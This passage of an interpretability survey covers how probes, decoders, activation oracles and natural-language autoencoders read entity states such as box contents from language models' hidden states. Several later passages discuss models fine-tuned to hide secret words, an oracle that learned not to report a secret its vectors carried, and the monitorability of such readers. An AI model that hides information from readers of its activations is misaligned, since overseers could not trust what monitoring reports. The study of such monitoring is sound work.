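Sending everything without a probe would take 3,000 bits. The clear record shortens the message far more than the other one does because its probe learns the pattern from few examples. This difference would remain even if both probes reached the same accuracy with enough data.

The other method prices the probe's weights directly:

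L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y | h)].

α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and KL measures how many bits it takes to get from one to the other. The second term is the expected cost of the labels. This method also prunes unnecessary units. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 inputs to its second and third weight matrices for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for random tags.

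Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with that larger probe. The code lengths below are for the block method, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

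On the word vectors, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real tags, but the random tags had a much longer code. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. On real tags, the first layer had the higher accuracy with one seed and the second layer with another, but the first layer had the shorter code every time. Selectivity was higher for the second layer because it increases when a representation makes words harder to identify, whereas the code length for the real tags does not improve for that reason.

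For an entity study, a short code would show that an entity's state is easy to learn from the hidden states. But the code could also be short because the probe quickly learned a simple rule and applied it to a record of the text.

### Information beyond a baseline

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from a weakness in the ordinary definition of information. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, even for someone who has no hope of decrypting it. The paper's alternative, V-information, counts only what a chosen family of predictors V can extract. V might be all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label Y that remains after seeing R is the average cost of the label under the best predictor f in the family:

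H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | R)].

(Strictly, it is the lowest value that predictors in V can approach.) The usable information is the drop in uncertainty:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

Computation can increase usable information, unlike ordinary information. A model can turn a text into vectors from which a linear probe extracts much more than it could from the words. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a representation encodes a property so nonlinearly that total information is high but usable information is low.

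Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, add a baseline B to this definition. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can be misleading if the two succeed on different cases. They instead train one probe on B and the hidden state joined together, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h).

Suppose the key starts in one of seven boxes, chosen at random, and stays there in 80% of stories. In the remaining 20%, someone moves it to one of the other six. The baseline B is the starting box. The hidden state h records the destination if the key moved and is blank otherwise.

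| Input to a linear probe | Accuracy | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 2.81 |
| Starting box | 80.0% | 1.24 |
| Hidden state | 31.4% | 2.25 |
| Both | 100% | 0 |

By subtraction, the hidden state scores about 1.01 bits worse than the starting box, as if the model had encoded less than the opening sentence contains. Conditional probing shows that the hidden state adds 1.24 bits to the starting box, which is all the information about moves that the starting box lacks. A hidden state that only repeated the starting box would add 0 bits. Conditional probing would be a more sensitive test than the comparison with the "no change" rule used for the beaker results.

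Hewitt and colleagues revisited ELMo with conditional probing. Ordinary subtraction of the word vectors had given 0.20 bits of additional part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the gap between the layers was therefore due to information that the word vectors already supplied, though the first layer still had slightly more. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors persisted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

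### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the search for weak or selective probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody can measure H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average cost in bits, H_q(T | R), is never below it. So

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

and the better the probe, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. A weak probe only makes the estimate worse. From this standpoint, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

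Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalizing memorization, which is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their one-hidden-layer probe often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals, and suspected that it was combining separate clues in the hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues reply that a probe with fewer errors overall is less likely to mislead. Instead of using control tasks, they compare a representation with a simplified version of itself, such as one that keeps only the identity of the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds the two kinds of control equivalent as long as they are randomized.

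Processing can't add information about T that was not in the text S, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two texts produce the same vectors, one could in principle reconstruct the text from R, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S) as well. In that case, their argument implies that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure a fact about language rather than about BERT.

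In practice, Pimentel and colleagues' estimates depended on how easily a probe could extract the information. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than the identity of the word. But in six of eleven languages, the best of 50 neural probes extracted less part-of-speech information from BERT than from fixed word vectors. In Turkish, the difference was 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data and conclude that researchers should define and measure ease of extraction, although they don't do so themselves. Hewitt and colleagues accept the proof but conclude from it that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate.

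### Two meanings of "encoded"

Pimentel and colleagues say hidden states encode the key's location if the states determine it in principle. Researchers who prefer selective probes or V-information instead require that a specified, limited classifier be able to read the location from the states. An entity study may therefore find that the location is encoded under one definition but not the other.

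The sentences of a box story determine every location, so under the first definition the result of probing is known before a probe is trained. Any vectors that preserve the text meet that definition, including those from a transformer with random weights. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about mathematics problems, where the question already determines the answer and what matters is whether a model can extract it.

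An elaborate decoder located the objects in Liu's study far more accurately than a linear probe did, and a trained decoder read the beakers' states from BART far better than a linear probe. This information counts as encoded on the first definition, but much of it is unusable on the second if the probes are restricted to linear ones. The second definition is more useful for finding out what a model has worked out, because it can distinguish a trained model from a random one, though the result always depends on the probe.

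The two definitions agree in some cases. Under both, a left-to-right model's hidden state at the first mention of "key" does not encode a later move.

Limiting the probe's capacity doesn't fully solve the problem either. A classifier that can't memorize 700 arbitrary answers may still be able to learn the short rule that an object is wherever the last move put it. Control tasks with random labels can't detect such a rule. Detecting it requires a control that changes what the instructions mean.

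## Decoders that can work out the state from a record of the text

A model's hidden states might contain only a list of the events in the box story, and the probe might work out from that list that the key is in Box 2. Such a probe would still do well on new stories, objects and wordings, because the rules it has learned apply to those too.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) call this possibility the syntactic record hypothesis and test it by changing what the events mean.

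### Changing the meaning of the commands

Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and handles markers. Each of the 500,000 training texts contains five pairs of input and output grids, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turns each input into its output. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids. The training texts never include the grids in between, so the model could only have inferred the robot's position partway through a program.

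As the model writes a program, Jin and Rinard save its hidden state, averaged over the layers, after each command. They train probes to predict the robot's direction, its distance from the starting square in each dimension, and whether it faces an obstacle. They score the probes by the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

The control keeps the programs and the hidden states but runs the programs under new rules that swap the commands' meanings. This gives new correct states, and a new probe is trained to predict them from the original hidden states.

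| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move forward |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move forward | move forward | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |

Suppose a robot facing north, with nothing in its way, runs the program "turnRight, move, pickMarker, move". Under the original rules, it ends two squares east of its start, facing east. Under the flip rules, it ends two squares west, facing west. Under the adversarial rules, it moves one square north, turns left, turns right and turns left again, and ends one square north of its start, facing west.

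If the hidden states hold only the list of commands, a probe should learn any of these rule books about equally well. If they hold the robot's actual position, the probe for the original rules has an advantage, because it can read the answer directly while the other probes have to compute theirs. A control with random labels can't distinguish these cases, because it removes the step-by-step structure that lets a probe learn rules.

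The scores below are for the robot's current state, in percent.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All three probes do best with the original rules. The hidden states and probe designs are the same in every column, so the difference in scores is attributable to the model and suggests that training organised the vectors around what the commands actually do.

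But 76.1% is a high score for states the model had no reason to compute, since nothing in its training used "turnRight" to mean "move forward". The probe with two hidden layers must have derived most of those answers itself, from a record of the commands or from the real states, with some help from states that are common anyway. A reader could not tell this from the 82.3% alone. The second hidden layer adds 9.4 points under the adversarial rules and only 3.2 under the original ones, as expected if the probe uses the extra capacity to learn rules.

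The scores for earlier and later states support the same conclusion. For the state two commands back, the most powerful probe scores only 2.3 points lower with the adversarial rules (83.1% against 85.4%). The model has already written those commands, and the probe can apply any set of rules to them. For the state two commands ahead, which depends on commands the model has not yet written, the score drops by almost 12 points.

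Early in training, the model wrote nearly the same program whatever the grids showed, at one point always nine pickMarker commands. Probes for the original rules scored well because there was hardly anything to predict. Probes for the flip rules scored equally well, and the two sets of scores diverged only as the model learned to write correct programs. This control showed that the high early scores had nothing to do with the model's understanding of the commands.

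### The causal version

A second paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), raises two objections to the adversarial rules. First, the probes predict only position, direction and obstacles, so pickMarker and putMarker normally don't change the labels. Under the adversarial rules both commands turn the robot, so every command affects the labels. This may make the new states harder to predict from any vectors, which could explain part of the drop. Second, the model's input included the final grid, which reveals something about the real rules. Only the second objection applies to the flip rules.

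The paper then asks what an ideal control would measure. The rules of the grid world affect a probe's score by three routes: through the texts that trained the language model, through the labels that trained the probe, and through the labels that test it. Only the first concerns the model. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the model learned from a world with rules A and the probe trains and tests on rules B. With M for the real rules and M′ for the alternative, the model's contribution is

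acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

Measuring the second term means training another language model on a world with different rules. The relabelling control measures something cheaper, which needs only a second probe:

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

The difference that is easier to measure can't exceed the harder one as long as acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), because it then subtracts a number at least as large. *Latent Causal Probing* adds a further condition, acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M), so that the conclusion doesn't depend on which of the two worlds is the real one. In other words, the alternative rules must be no harder than the real ones. A positive difference is then a lower bound on what the model contributes.

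To meet the conditions, Jin and Rinard swapped only the meanings of "move", "turn left" and "turn right", which play symmetrical roles. They also used randomly generated programs and replaced the final grid with a copy of the first. The gap remained, but it was much smaller than it might appear from the raw scores.

| States | Raw score, one / two hidden layers | Gap in points, one / two hidden layers |
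|---|---|---|
| After 6 to 10 commands, a length that training texts show as a final grid | about 48 / 51 | about 12 / 15 |
| After fewer or more commands, which they never show | about 52 / 58 | about 4 / 7 |

The second row has higher raw scores but smaller gaps. The control suggests that the model represents the unseen states worse, although the raw scores alone would suggest the opposite.

The size of the gap depends on the alternative chosen. When Jin and Rinard swapped only "turn left" and "turn right", the gap was roughly zero. This swap usually mirrors the robot's path, so a probe can read the true state and mirror it. They don't count this result as evidence against the model, since one valid alternative with a positive gap is enough to support their claim.

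A relabelled box story would have the same problem if it only renumbered the boxes, because a probe could read the true box number and add one. The new rule would have to change how events combine, for instance by making "Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2" mean that the two boxes swap contents. One would then have to check that swapping is no harder to learn than moving, which is not obvious. For some properties, there is no alternative world to imagine. *Latent Causal Probing* gives the example of a language in which "dog" is an adverb.

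### Structured decoding of bAbI stories

For natural-language stories, the more common approach has been to build a decoder that is good at tracking state and see how much it recovers. Liu does this with bAbI, a collection of simple generated stories in which people walk between rooms and carry things. The stories have four people, three objects and six rooms. A simulator labels every sentence with each person's location, each object's holder and each object's location. The decoders take one vector per sentence from frozen Qwen2.5-7B, and Liu trains them on 2,800 stories and tests them on another 1,200.

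The decoder that located 98.1% of objects has three parts.

1. A small network with one hidden layer reads each sentence's vector h(t) separately and turns it into scores.
2. A chain model combines these scores into one sequence of locations for each person and one sequence of holders for each object.
3. A fixed rule, which Liu wrote by hand, derives the objects' locations. An object that someone holds is where its holder is, and an object that nobody holds stays where it was.

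The second part gives a whole sequence of states y the score

s(y, h) = π(y₁) + Σ u_t(y_t) + Σ [A(y_{t−1}, y_t) + B_t(y_{t−1}, y_t)].

Here π scores the starting state, and u_t measures how well a state fits sentence t. A scores each possible change of state, including no change, and is the same for every sentence. B_t adjusts those scores for sentence t. The decoder picks the sequence of states with the highest total score.

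In the following story, the second column is all that the vectors need to supply.

| Sentence | Event in this sentence | Mary's location | Football's holder | Football's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen. | Mary enters the kitchen | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| Mary picked up the football. | Mary takes the football | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| Mary went to the garden. | Mary enters the garden | garden | Mary | garden |
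| Mary put down the football. | Mary drops the football | garden | nobody | garden |
| Mary went to the office. | Mary enters the office | office | nobody | garden |

The fourth sentence names no room. B₄ can give a high score to Mary staying where she is, and the chain carries "garden" over from the third sentence. At the fifth sentence, B₅ can give a high score to any change that ends in the office. The holder chain records that Mary no longer has the football, and the handwritten rule then leaves it in the garden. So the decoder stores the state, updates it and connects the two chains, and no vector has to contain more than the event in its own sentence.

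Liu's other decoders show which of these ingredients matter.

| Decoder | Objects located correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained on object locations | 42.0% |
| One hidden layer with A and B, trained on object locations | 51.5% |
| People and holders with the carrying rule, no transitions | 46.2% |
| The same with A only | 67.4% |
| The same with A and B | 98.1% |

The sentence-dependent transitions help little without the intermediate labels and the carrying rule, and vice versa. The labels and the rule are not enough alone because they give Mary the same tendency to stay put whether or not the sentence moves her. Without the transitions, the network's intermediate answers place people correctly only 50.9% of the time, compared with 98.7% when all three are used. From a single vector, the network can apparently read whether a sentence moves Mary much better than it can read where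 she is.

Liu also ran the text-only comparison that this design needs, giving the decoder only the input embeddings of the current sentence instead of Qwen's hidden states. These embeddings are the word vectors before the first layer, so they contain nothing about earlier sentences. The decoder located 98.5% of objects with the embeddings and 98.1% with the hidden states, and each figure varied by about 0.3 points between runs.

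The 98.1% is therefore almost no evidence about whether Qwen tracks the football, because the decoder tracks it well enough to get the same result with or without the language model's help. The choice of model also made little difference. Five models with between half a billion and eight billion parameters gave scores between 97.2% and 98.7%, and the smallest did better than the largest. The decoder didn't depend on later sentences either, since a version that used only the sentences read so far still scored 97.3%.

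Also running the linear probe on the input embeddings would show how much of its 42.0% score came from Qwen's processing. The probe's low score is also consistent with a model that works out a location only when asked for it, as Tang and colleagues conclude for the boxes.

### Putting the question to a language model

A language model is a far more powerful decoder than any of these, and researchers have begun to use one to read the saved vectors. This is also post-conditioning, because the entity is named only in a question given to a second run, which receives those vectors.

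The simplest version needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the source text and save the hidden state h of one token at one layer.
2. Start another run, of the same or a different model, on a prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's hidden state with f(h), where f either leaves h unchanged or translates it for the other model.
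4. Let the run continue and read what it writes.

From the last word of "Alexander the Great", the method produced a description of Great Britain at an early layer, then of the Great Depression and finally of Alexander at later layers. It beat trained probes on six of twelve tasks that involve identifying an attribute of an entity, and did about as well as them on five others.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that although the second run can't take anything more from the source text, its remaining layers can add information that wasn't in the hidden state. For example, if the prompt is "The capital of X is" and the answer is "Paris", the hidden state may have contained only the fact that X is France.

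Later methods train the model that reads the hidden states. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) define the task as answering open-ended questions about a model's hidden states. To make training data, they put an instruction before an ordinary text and have GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then fine-tune a copy of the model to answer the questions from the hidden states the original model computed for the text.

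Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widen the training to about a million examples. Besides questions about instructions, these include yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words just before or after the tokens whose vectors the oracle receives. They add each saved vector v to the hidden state h of a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

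With such an oracle, a researcher could save the vectors from the box story and ask which box holds the key, without first labeling thousands of stories. This flexibility also makes the answer hard to interpret, because the word-prediction task practically trains the oracle to recover the surrounding text, and a capable language model can then track the key through a few sentences by itself.

### Whether the answers go beyond the text

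Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this worry on six kinds of question, such as the currency of a country named in the text. A Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained with LatentQA, answered 64% of questions correctly on average from hidden states. The same model without that training also answered 64% correctly when given the text instead of hidden states. Patchscopes reached 38%. With a Ministral model, reading the text scored 68%, compared with 61% for LatentQA and 27% for Patchscopes.

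They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states and passed only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Its scores on the six kinds of question again average 64%. This procedure implements the syntactic record hypothesis literally, by recovering the words from the vectors and answering from those words. The result doesn't prove that the LatentQA reader works this way, but it shows that doing so is enough to reach the reader's scores.

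A further experiment separated information learned by the reader from information learned by the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues fine-tuned the studied model on invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food that doesn't exist, and confirmed that it had learned them. Neither method recovered any of these attributes. When only the reader had learned about the invented people, it still gave the correct attribute 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the attribute, although a faithful reader should have found none to report. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the reader was clearly drawing on something other than the vectors.

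Karvonen, Chua and colleagues got a more encouraging result from a similar test on activation oracles. They fine-tuned models on 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food or sport. The oracles had not been trained on these people. They answered correctly about 14% of the time on three open models, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore read some information that isn't in the text, but they miss most of it, since the fine-tuned open models could answer over 80% of such questions themselves.

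Stories about boxes are a much less favourable case for reading hidden states than secret biographies. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that, under its formal definition, a reader of hidden states can outperform a reader of the transcript only on information that the transcript lacks. So when an oracle names the box that holds the key, a second copy of the model could have worked out the same answer from the story.

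The model's mistakes would be more revealing. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the studied model and the reader give different answers. In the box story, for example, the text might put the key in Box 2, and the reader might answer "Box 2" when given the text while the studied model answers "Box 3". If the reader switches to "Box 3" when given the studied model's vectors, it is very unlikely to have got that answer by reconstructing the text.

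Another way around the problem is to keep the text fixed and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses copies of a model fine-tuned to hide different secret words. The reader gives a different answer for each of three copies of the same base model, even though the prompt is identical, so reconstructing the text can't explain the differences. Jin and Rinard's control instead keeps the vectors fixed and changes the answers, but both controls break the link between the words and the correct response.

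The readers in that study are natural language autoencoders. One half describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that repeating the original text word for word is a degenerate solution to the training goal, but they find cases where the descriptions help. They tested Qwen3-8B on identifying a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, with 32 phrasings of the question. For almost every phrasing, the model did better with descriptions of a few of its own hidden states than with the text.

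This evidence counts against the strongest form of the critique, but all three properties can in principle be inferred from the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions apparently reveal information that is in Qwen's vectors but missing from Qwen's answers. So whether a readout "adds to the text" depends on who would otherwise read the text, much as usable information depends on the choice of probe.

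In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) try to remove the shortcut from the training data. They have a language model split a chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the words of the first. In a test that asks why a model is about to abandon its line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from one token's vector and 2.10 from the last 50, which beat Qwen3-8B with the full text. But oracles they trained further on a set of narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. A probe may well still be the better tool for a question as specific as the key's location.

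Outside tests with hidden secrets, it has also been hard to show that decoders have an advantage over the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked an AI agent to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also consult activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or a tool that splits hidden states into labelled features. None of these tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two models studied, and this held for all three families of agent tested. The tools changed individual answers, but they misled the agent about as often as they helped it.

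An oracle usually answers even when it has little information, so its fluent answers can also be wrong. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle named a model's secret word correctly 46.6% of the time from one token's vector. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the answers were correct, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained.

A missing answer is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that each hide a secret word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the word 94% of the time, while one trained on a model hiding that word named it 35% of the time. Linear probes could still find the word in the second oracle's hidden states, so the vectors had carried the information into the oracle, and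 the oracle had learned not to report it.

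## Whether states are kept up to date or assembled when asked

Using a post-conditioned probe to find the key's location assumes that the model works out the location before anyone asks. The model may not need to. It could leave each sentence's information in place and combine the relevant pieces only when asked about the key. The probe could then fail even on a model that answers every question correctly, because the state it is meant to read doesn't exist yet. Tang and colleagues conclude that language models handle the box task this way. Their argument builds on earlier work on the simpler problem of how a model links an entity to a fact that never changes.

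### Binding by tags

"Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand" has the same words as a sentence with the two countries exchanged. A model therefore has to record which name goes with which country, and this link is called binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model adds a tag to both members of each pair:

vector of the entity in pair k = f(entity) + b(k)

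vector of the attribute in pair k = f′(attribute) + b′(k)

The first term depends on the word, and the second depends only on the pair. The model answers a question about Alice by looking up the country whose tag matches the one on "Alice".

To test the formula, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples, then added it to the hidden states of one country and subtracted it from those of the other. This should swap the tags and leave the countries unchanged. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the share of answers that agreed with the text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%, because the tags matched again. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

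The tags are fairly general. In texts with three pairs, tag differences measured on a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy on a task about countries, compared with 88% for differences measured on the countries task itself and 33% for guessing. However, differences measured on short biographies reached only 47%, and the model used a different mechanism for one question format.

If the formula is right, neither word's vector contains the whole fact. The vector at "Alice" represents Alice and the first pair, and the vector at "France" represents France and the first pair. The readout has to compare the two vectors, so a probe that reads only the mentions of Alice would find no country there, although the model can easily answer the question.

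### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a readout that makes this comparison. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The model is Tulu 2, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and instruction tuning. The readout works as follows:

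1. Four linear probes scan every token for names, countries, occupations and foods.
2. For each country, occupation or food, the readout computes how well its tag matches the tag on each name.
3. It assigns the attribute to the name with the best match.

The match between tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = z(s)ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z(t),

where z(s) and z(t) are their hidden states, U selects 50 directions out of 5,120 and S gives each direction a weight. The 50 directions are meant to contain the tags and nothing else.

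The readout got all six facts right in 97% of the simple template texts, 55% of the same texts rewritten as short stories and 26% of their Spanish translations. Asking the model questions got all six right in 100%, 93% and 40%. A single mistake makes the whole text count as wrong, so Feng and colleagues also divide the number of facts in both the readout and the correct list by the number in either. On this measure the readout scored 0.99, 0.90 and 0.78.

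Replacing the chosen directions with 50 random ones gave a score of 0.33 on the template texts. Random matching should give this score, because it would get half of the six facts right, and 3 / (6 + 6 − 3) = 0.33. The links therefore come from the chosen directions, since the four word probes supply only the words.

This works even though nobody asks the model anything, so it is post-conditioning in the strict sense. The readout doesn't depend on the answer the model is about to give. When the text began with an instruction to always answer the opposite, the model's answers were completely right for 7% of the template texts, while the readout was completely right for 98%.

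But these facts never change. Suppose one sentence puts the key in Box 1 and the next moves it to Box 3. Matching tags might link the key to both boxes, and the match alone wouldn't show which link is current. Feng and colleagues leave state changes to later work. They also found that in texts about three people, their measure didn't clearly separate the second person from the third.

### One question, step by step

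Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how Llama-7B finds an answer in the box task when nothing moves. They looked for the attention heads that matter, a head being one of the attention sums that a layer runs side by side. Suppose the text places the apple in Box F, the key in Box Q and the bell in Box X, and ends with "Box Q contains the". The heads they found fall into four groups, which act in this order:

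1. At the first "Q", heads collect information about that part of the text, including its place in the list, which is second.
2. At the "Q" in the question, other heads attend to the first "Q" and copy the place.
3. At the final "the", heads attend to the "Q" in the question and copy the place again.
4. In later layers, heads at "the" use the place to attend to "key", and raise the probability of "key" as the next word.

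Prakash and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside these groups with that head's average output. With only the remaining 72 heads intact, the model answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model. Guessing among the seven boxes would give 14%. The model passes a position along from token to token and fetches the object only in the last step. It takes the object from the token "key", even though the first "Q" comes later in the sentence and could have stored a copy.

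*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes this pattern in general terms. At an early token, the model creates a reference, such as "first character" or "second character". It keeps one copy beside the information as an address and moves another to a later token as a pointer. When the two match, attention retrieves the information.

Position alone is not enough in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using pairs of texts like these:

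| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | The question is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Text B | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

They copied the hidden state of the last token from a run on text B into a run on text A. If that hidden state contained a position, the answer should change from tea to jam, the second item in text A. If it contained the name Ann, the answer should be ale. If it contained a direct pointer to the word "pie", which is the answer in text B, the answer should be pie.

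The model used all three mechanisms. In a list of 20 pairs, position alone determined the answer only near the start and end, and in the middle it accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour. A combination of the three mechanisms predicted the model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

This seems to conflict with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that binding hardly depends on position, but their test shifted the position encoding of vectors that the model had already computed. If the model stores the order number in a word's vector when it first processes the word, shifting the position encoding later would not change that number. Feng and colleagues find that their binding directions partly record the order of the words.

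In all of these mechanisms, the answer reaches the last token only after the target appears in the question, and none of them requires a list of what each box contains.

### Global, local and mention probes

Tang and colleagues ask what happens when the contents of the boxes change, using a slightly reworded version of Kim and Schuster's box task. They study Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), CodeLlama (13 billion) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion), though most of their results are for CodeLlama. The probing prompts contain no worked examples.

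Each text ends with words like "Box 1 contains the", and the probes read the hidden state of that last "the". Every layer has three sets of 100 linear probes, one probe per object in each set. In an example text, Box 0 starts with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, Box 2 with a clock and a jar, and each of the other four boxes with one object. The instructions are then to put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar and move the apple to Box 1.

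| Probes | Question for each object | Correct answers when the text asks about Box 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box is it in, if any? | Apple, peach and watch in Box 1, clock in Box 2, four others in their own boxes, 92 not present |
| Local | Is it in the box that the text asks about? | Yes for the apple, peach and watch, no for 97 others |
| Mention | Does the text mention it? | Yes for nine objects, including the jar, no for 91 others |

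If CodeLlama kept a running record of all the boxes, the global probes should do well whichever box is being queried. But on objects mentioned in the text, their accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer (chance is about 0.12). The local probes reached almost 0.9 (chance is about 0.5), and the mention probes were also very accurate. Llama showed the same pattern. Probes can evidently read from the last hidden state which objects have been mentioned and something about the queried box, but little about the other boxes.

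The contrast between 0.3 and 0.9 is less dramatic than it looks, because a mentioned object is in any particular box roughly one time in seven, and a local probe that always answered no would be right about 86% of the time. Recall and precision are more informative. The local probes found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of their yes answers were correct. They can therefore read the contents of the box to a fair degree, but what they read is not a clean copy of the state.

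### Looking for updates across tokens and layers

CodeLlama might still keep a record somewhere other than the last token, for example by storing the new contents of Box 1 at the number "1" whenever an instruction changes that box. Tang and colleagues always put the object before the box number in their instructions, so the vector at the number can reflect the whole instruction and everything before it. They trained probes at these numbers, and at the box number in the question, to read what the box holds at that point.

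| Where the probe reads | Model | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an instruction | CodeLlama | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in an instruction | Llama 3.1 | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| Box number in the question | CodeLlama | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | CodeLlama | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows have nearly the same accuracy but very different precision. When the CodeLlama probes read from the numbers in the instructions, about seven out of eight of their yes answers were wrong. The contents of the box become reasonably easy to read only at the final "the".

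Tang and colleagues conclude that the last token collects the relevant instructions in parallel, instead of working through them one at a time from layer to layer. In the example, Box 1 holds first the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally the apple too. If the model applied the instructions in sequence, probes for the earlier contents should do best in earlier layers. But they peaked at about the same layers as the probes for the final contents, with lower accuracy. This held for different numbers of instructions and for both CodeLlama and Llama.

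This test is somewhat imprecise, because successive states of a box share most of their objects, so a probe for an earlier state can do fairly well by reading the final one. Parallel collection must also take order into account. Llama rarely makes mistakes when a removed object returns, so it must somehow distinguish the latest instruction from earlier ones.

CodeLlama's wrong answers fit assembly on demand fairly well. After a single "put" instruction, its first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It tended to list either the objects from the opening description or the newly added ones, rarely both. A model reading from one updated entry for the box should be able to list both.

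Tang and colleagues also traced the heads that handle "put" and again found four groups, with the same roles that Prakash and colleagues describe. The heads that fetch the object overlap considerably with those used for the opening description, but the heads that link objects to box numbers are mostly different. A "put" instruction seems to create another binding alongside the old one, whereas removal works by tagging the removed object.

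### What the failed probes rule out

A low score at the last token is good evidence against one kind of record, a complete list of locations that a linear probe can read from a single vector. Tang and colleagues also probed the other tokens of the question and the full stop after the last instruction, but the final "the" gave the best results.

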